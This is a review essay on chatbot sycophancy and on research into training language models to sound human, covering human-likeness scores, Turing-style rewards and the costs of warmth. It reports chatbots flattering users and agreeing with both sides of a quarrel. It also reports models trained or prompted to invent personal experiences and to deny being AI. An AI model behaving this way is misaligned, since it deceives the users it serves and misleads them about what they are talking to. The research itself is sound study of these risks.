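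### Does flattery need a human flatterer?

One theory is that flattery works in much the same way whether it comes from a person or a machine. People want to think well of themselves, and a compliment satisfies that wish. They also tend to treat computers as social actors, applying the habits of human conversation without considering whether those habits make sense. Du and colleagues cite studies in which praise from a computer pleased people even when they knew it was insincere or inaccurate. Research on human flatterers has found something similar.

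This theory predicts that reminding people they are talking to a machine will do little to stop flattery from working. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such reminders with 2,610 people, who each talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. A banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. But participants without a banner probably already knew they were talking to an AI, so the result doesn't show that people would respond the same way to a human flatterer.

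Two other banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. The warnings slightly reduced moral trust (d of −0.18 and −0.16), but participants felt just as well understood. They were also about as convinced that they had been right in the conflict, though the experiment can't rule out a small effect.

Flattery may even be more appealing when it comes from a machine. People in the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues described the sycophantic chatbot as objective and fair about as often as the critical one. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*, which covers the published version of that research, the flattering chatbots appealed more to people who saw them as entirely objective. People may value a machine's agreement because, unlike a loyal friend, it has no obvious reason to favour them. If so, they like the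 machine partly because it seems unlike a person.

Human and machine flattery also differ in how easily people can see through them. Du and colleagues note that human flatterers often act in front of others, who may ridicule them, and may steer the conversation toward a chance to praise. A chatbot usually flatters in private, and only after the user expresses an opinion or feeling. It may also abandon its position as soon as the user objects.

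That last habit supports the opposing argument, that constant agreement reveals a partner with no view of its own. Agreement is evidence of what a partner thinks only if the partner might have disagreed. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his poem is a masterpiece, and it agrees. The next day he says the poem is rubbish, and it agrees again. He has reason to discount both answers.

When Naveed and Fain gave the strongly sycophantic version of their chatbot both sides of a quarrel, it cleared both parties in 63% of cases, compared with 19% for the objective version. Most users never run this test, and someone who described only their own side would just have seen a chatbot that agreed with them.

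The participants in Sun and Wang's experiment had a better chance of noticing the agreement, because the agreeing chatbots began with a balanced overview and then moved to the participant's side. Even so, one man whose chatbot was neutral in manner thought it had agreed because "I was making good points". Among those whose chatbot both agreed and paid compliments, 26 were sceptical, and some thought it disingenuous or manipulative. One participant disliked the constant agreement but still compared the chatbot to a human "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously.

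## Can the assistant style be trained away, and at what cost?

Engineers can train much of the assistant style out of a chatbot, sometimes in a few hours. People then tend to find the chatbot more human, although the tests so far have used fairly small models and short exchanges. The clearest measured drawback is that the chatbot follows instructions less well. It may also stop identifying itself as a machine. Accuracy doesn't have to drop, but it does when engineers make a chatbot warmer.

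### Turning human-likeness into a score

To train a model to sound human, engineers need a way to score how human its replies sound. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) built such a score from the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's three-party games. They dropped every game in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words, which left 557 games. The original interrogators had picked the human in 54.6% of these.

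The interrogators' explanations were often wrong and had no consistent format, so the researchers had GPT-5 read each pair of conversations, guess which witness was human and give three to five reasons. It guessed right 64.8% of the time. Software grouped its 2,735 reasons by meaning, and a language model condensed the groups into 32 supposedly human traits, such as "Uses casual, playful humor."

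GPT-5 then read each witness's conversation separately and rated from 1 to 5 how well each trait fit. Finally, the researchers used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to find a weight for each trait. With the 16 most heavily weighted traits, the result is:

score = (weight × rating, added up over the 16 traits) − 2.66

chance that the witness is human = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score)

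The method correctly classified 77.5% of witnesses with all 32 traits and 77.1% with 16, in games that the researchers had held back from the regression. The 32 traits came from the same games, so these figures may be slightly too high. A better check used 146 conversations between doctors and patients about cancer, half of them with an AI patient. A randomly chosen human patient scored higher than a randomly chosen AI one about 91% of the time, though the AI was GPT-3.5, which was already old.

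### What the weights mean

The table shows eight of the 16 traits. The last column gives the factor by which one extra rating point multiplies the odds that a witness is human, if the other ratings stay the same.

| Trait | Weight | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies without over-explaining | +1.37 | × 3.9 |
| Small typos and informal grammar | +0.71 | × 2.0 |
| Lower-case texting style | +0.47 | × 1.6 |
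| Sometimes impatient, ends the chat quickly | +0.26 | × 1.3 |
| Slang and abbreviations | −0.22 | × 0.80 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 | × 0.65 |
| Niche cultural references | −0.50 | × 0.61 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 | × 0.48 |

Brief, casual replies matter far more than any other trait. By my calculation, a witness rated 3 on all 16 traits has a 20% chance of being human. If only the rating for brief, casual replies rises to 5, the chance rises to 80%.

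The negative weights are surprising because GPT-5 had proposed every one of these traits as a sign of a human. One reason for them is that the traits are correlated. People who text briefly also tend to use slang, so the weight for brevity may already account for the link between slang and being human. A negative weight for slang means only that, among witnesses who were equally brief, equally careless about typing and equal on the other traits, those who used more slang were more often machines. Slang could still be more common among people overall.

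The other reason is that many of these machines were prompted to sound casual. In about half of Jones and Bergen's games, the machine had the persona prompt, which called for slang and familiarity with internet culture. If those machines used more slang than real students do, slang would be evidence in this data that a witness was a machine. It might suggest a human if all the machines had been ordinary assistants.

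The same caution applies to the two traits closest to agreeableness. Impatience counted towards a witness being human and follow-up questions counted against it, as we would expect if machines were too nice. But the weight for impatience is small, and a machine can ask questions to avoid answering as well as to be friendly. The original list of 32 traits also included "Shows brief empathy and supportive reactions", but its weight was too small for the final 16. Once the other traits were known, this one barely helped predict whether a witness was human.

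### Training on the score

Hasan and colleagues next used the score to train models. They invented 1,800 patients, each with a reason to see a doctor, and gave 5% of them an unpleasant trait such as hostility or arrogance so that the conversations wouldn't all be polite. Eight language models wrote 12,600 imaginary consultations, seven for each patient, and GPT-5 rated them. The researchers then matched consultations that were about the same patient but had clearly different scores, which gave 7,175 pairs of a more and a less human-like version.

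They used these pairs for direct preference optimization on seven open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Scores rose in all seven, with no clear advantage for larger models. They examined one model, Qwen2.5-14B, trait by trait, and its largest change was in brief, casual replies. Both versions in every pair were machine-written, so the models learned from the most human-sounding machine text rather than from people.

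For the human test, 69 people played a doctor and chatted with two chatbots side by side, both playing the same patient. They then said which seemed more human-like and how sure they were. A preference they were certain of counted as a full win, a likely one as three quarters of a win, and a tie as half. The results cover 326 comparisons.

| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B after HAL training | 61.8% |
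| Qwen2.5-14B before it | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.3% |

This was not a Turing test, because there were no human patients and the participants knew that both partners were chatbots. Training produced a modest gain of 8 points. That figure isn't a head-to-head result between the two versions of Qwen, because each was also matched against GPT-4o-mini.

Afterwards, 55 participants described how they had decided. Of these, 22 mentioned brevity, 18 mentioned familiar AI markers such as the em dash, and 17 (nearly a third) mentioned excessive politeness or formality without being asked about either. The category doesn't separate politeness from formality.

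### Training against a judge

HAL's score rewards a fixed list of habits. A more direct approach rewards a model whenever a judge can't tell its replies from a person's. Much of this work comes from researchers who want simulated users, models that act as customers so that engineers can test an assistant without recruiting people.

Assistants are poor at playing a human user because they are too cooperative. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models on the human side of 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. Training worked better when they started from a base model, which had only learned to predict text, than from a model that was already an assistant. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of coding and mathematics problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when the purpose-built model did, because that model phrased requests less directly,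 as real people do.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, added the judge. Their model, Qwen3-8B, read some of a real person's earlier messages and a short description of that person, then wrote the person's next message. A much larger model compared this with what the person had really written. It gave a rating from 1, if the real message seemed more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the machine's did. The reward was:

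reward = (rating or 5, whichever is lower, − 1) ÷ 6

A rating of 4, meaning the judge couldn't choose, gave the model a reward of 0.5. Ratings of 5, 6 and 7 all gave 0.67. Wang and colleagues capped the reward there because in early trials the model had learned to seem more human than the real person, as GPT-4.5 did in 73% of its games. For each conversation, the model wrote four candidate messages, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

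In the human test, 360 people read a user's earlier messages and then chose which of two replies that user had written. Each cell of the table is based on 600 choices.

| Training | Machine's reply chosen, chat | Machine's reply chosen, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating real messages only | 49% | 41% |
| Plus a reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Plus the Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

The Turing reward clearly helped in chat. On Reddit, it did better than imitation alone but no better than the reward for similar content. Software judges also rated the Turing-trained replies about as close in content to the real messages as replies from the model rewarded for similar content. A more human style therefore didn't make the content less faithful here, although it had for Pagan and colleagues. But the human judges saw single messages and couldn't question the writer. Another language model,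 Claude Sonnet 4.6, was usually better than they were at spotting the machine, so the machine's messages still differed from human ones in ways that people missed.

Wang and colleagues also tried two far larger general models, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B, without special training. A software judge rated them little more human-like than the untrained Qwen3-8B. The researchers read the replies and found them wordy, overly hedged and more like an assistant's than a person's. Greater ability alone evidently doesn't remove the assistant style.

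The gap between assistants and their base models may widen as models improve. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predicted 25.9 million responses that people had given in psychology experiments. Base models improved from one generation to the next, but the versions trained as assistants predicted people less well than their base models, and the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These differences are small, and they concern choices in experiments rather than conversational manner. Further training can also make a model better at predicting people. Centaur, a model with extra training on human responses, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments it hadn't seen.

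### What is lost?

Çalık and Akkus (2025), in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, measured the loss of helpfulness most directly. They trained three assistants to prefer casual, personal answers to formal ones, which took two to four hours per model on two processors. They then had people compare each assistant's answers with the original version's. They also ran six standard tests, including IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions. The last two columns show changes in points.

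| Model | Chosen as more human-like | Following instructions | Average of five other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.6% | −9.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.5% | −3.0 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Nemo | 79.6% | −9.3 | +1.1 |

So the models kept about the same knowledge and reasoning ability, but became less likely to follow instructions exactly. This might help in a Turing test, since people don't always follow instructions either, but it is a fault in an assistant that has to produce a 200-word summary.

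The effect on accuracy depends on whether training makes a model's style warmer or colder. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote chatbot replies to be warmer and trained five models on them. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. It rose by 11 points when the user stated a false belief and by 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. For three models trained on cold, concise replies, the change ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer.

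Removing an assistant's warmth therefore doesn't have to make it less accurate, but adding warmth to make it seem human probably will. Shorter replies could also make it slightly less accurate. In the same experiments, each extra 100 characters went with an error rate about 0.3 points lower, and brevity is what HAL rewards most. Hasan and colleagues tested emotional intelligence rather than factual accuracy, and found no consistent loss. On one test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 41 to 49 points while Qwen2.5-14B fell from 55 to 52.

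There is less evidence on politeness. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure how human-like the tone of answers was, and found that people mostly preferred less human-like answers. The exception was greetings, where the preferred replies sounded about 3% more human-like, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. Training a model to be impatient could make it more realistic as a simulated patient for medical students, but it would make the model a bad receptionist.

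Honesty is the most serious loss. In one of Çalık and Akkus's training examples, the preferred answer passes on advice from "my grandma". The rejected answer explains that a language model has no personal experiences. The training therefore taught the models to invent personal experiences and to stop disclosing that they were language models. This probably explains some of their success in the comparisons, since the original assistants often revealed themselves with phrases like "I am just a language model".

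Instructions can have the same effect without any training. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots whether they were human or AI. The chatbots often said they were AI when they had ordinary instructions, but much less often when told to play a character such as "a female called Jane". Telling them never to admit to being AI could stop them from saying so almost completely. Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, want developers to build chatbots that answer this question honestly whatever role they are playing.

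A chatbot could keep a humanlike style, typing in lower case and getting bored, and still reply "yeah im an ai" when someone asks. It would do badly in a Turing test, where about a fifth of interrogators ask. So a chatbot can be honest about being a machine if it only has to talk naturally, but not if it has to pass the test. Wang and colleagues also worry that a model trained to write like one particular person is well suited to impersonating that person.

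### Why tells expire

A tell can weaken because machines change or because people do. In the earlier example, effusive thanks were three times as common in machines as in people. If engineers halve the machines' rate, the ratio falls to 1.5. The ratio also falls to 1.5 if the machines stay the same and people start giving effusive thanks twice as often.

Chatbots can change quickly. OpenAI withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update within days in April 2025. The best long-term records, though, track AI's favourite words in academic writing. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" became less common in the summaries of new papers after March and April 2024, around the time researchers publicly identified them as signs of AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which covers 14,262 papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, found that such words spiked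 in 2024 and had fallen back by 2026, although writers kept using AI. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) also describes AI's favourite words going in and out of use as the models develop.

These records can't show whether developers retrained their models or writers deleted the suspicious words. A word whose use has fallen may also still be a useful tell. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) counts a word as having risen and fallen if it reaches at least 1.5 times its starting frequency and then drops at least 5% below its peak. A word that went from 10 uses to 100 and then down to 90 would qualify, despite being nine times as common as at the start.

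Judges change too. In 2022, Jakesch's participants associated an impersonal tone with machines and warmth with people. By 2026, some of Hasan's participants cited excessive politeness and em dashes as signs of AI. The two studies used different people and different kinds of text, so the comparison is only suggestive, but people have probably learned something from years of using chatbots. Naous and colleagues cite work by Russell and colleagues (2025) in which frequent ChatGPT users detected AI text almost perfectly. A judge who learns a tell from using chatbots may keep relying on it after the machines have dropped it, and will then suspect people who naturally write that way.

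Finally, people may be starting to talk like chatbots. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which the use of "delve", "meticulous" and other words typical of ChatGPT rose abruptly after its release. The analysis attributed the rise to ChatGPT, based on an estimate of how common the words would otherwise have been. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate shift towards such words in unscripted speech, but treats the cause as less certain, because language changes anyway and nobody can observe the same years without chatbots.

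*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found a similar rise in news writing, though journalists may have used AI to write some of it. Speech is better evidence that people have adopted the words. But these studies counted vocabulary, not thanks, apologies or reassurance, so they don't show whether people are also picking up chatbots' manners.
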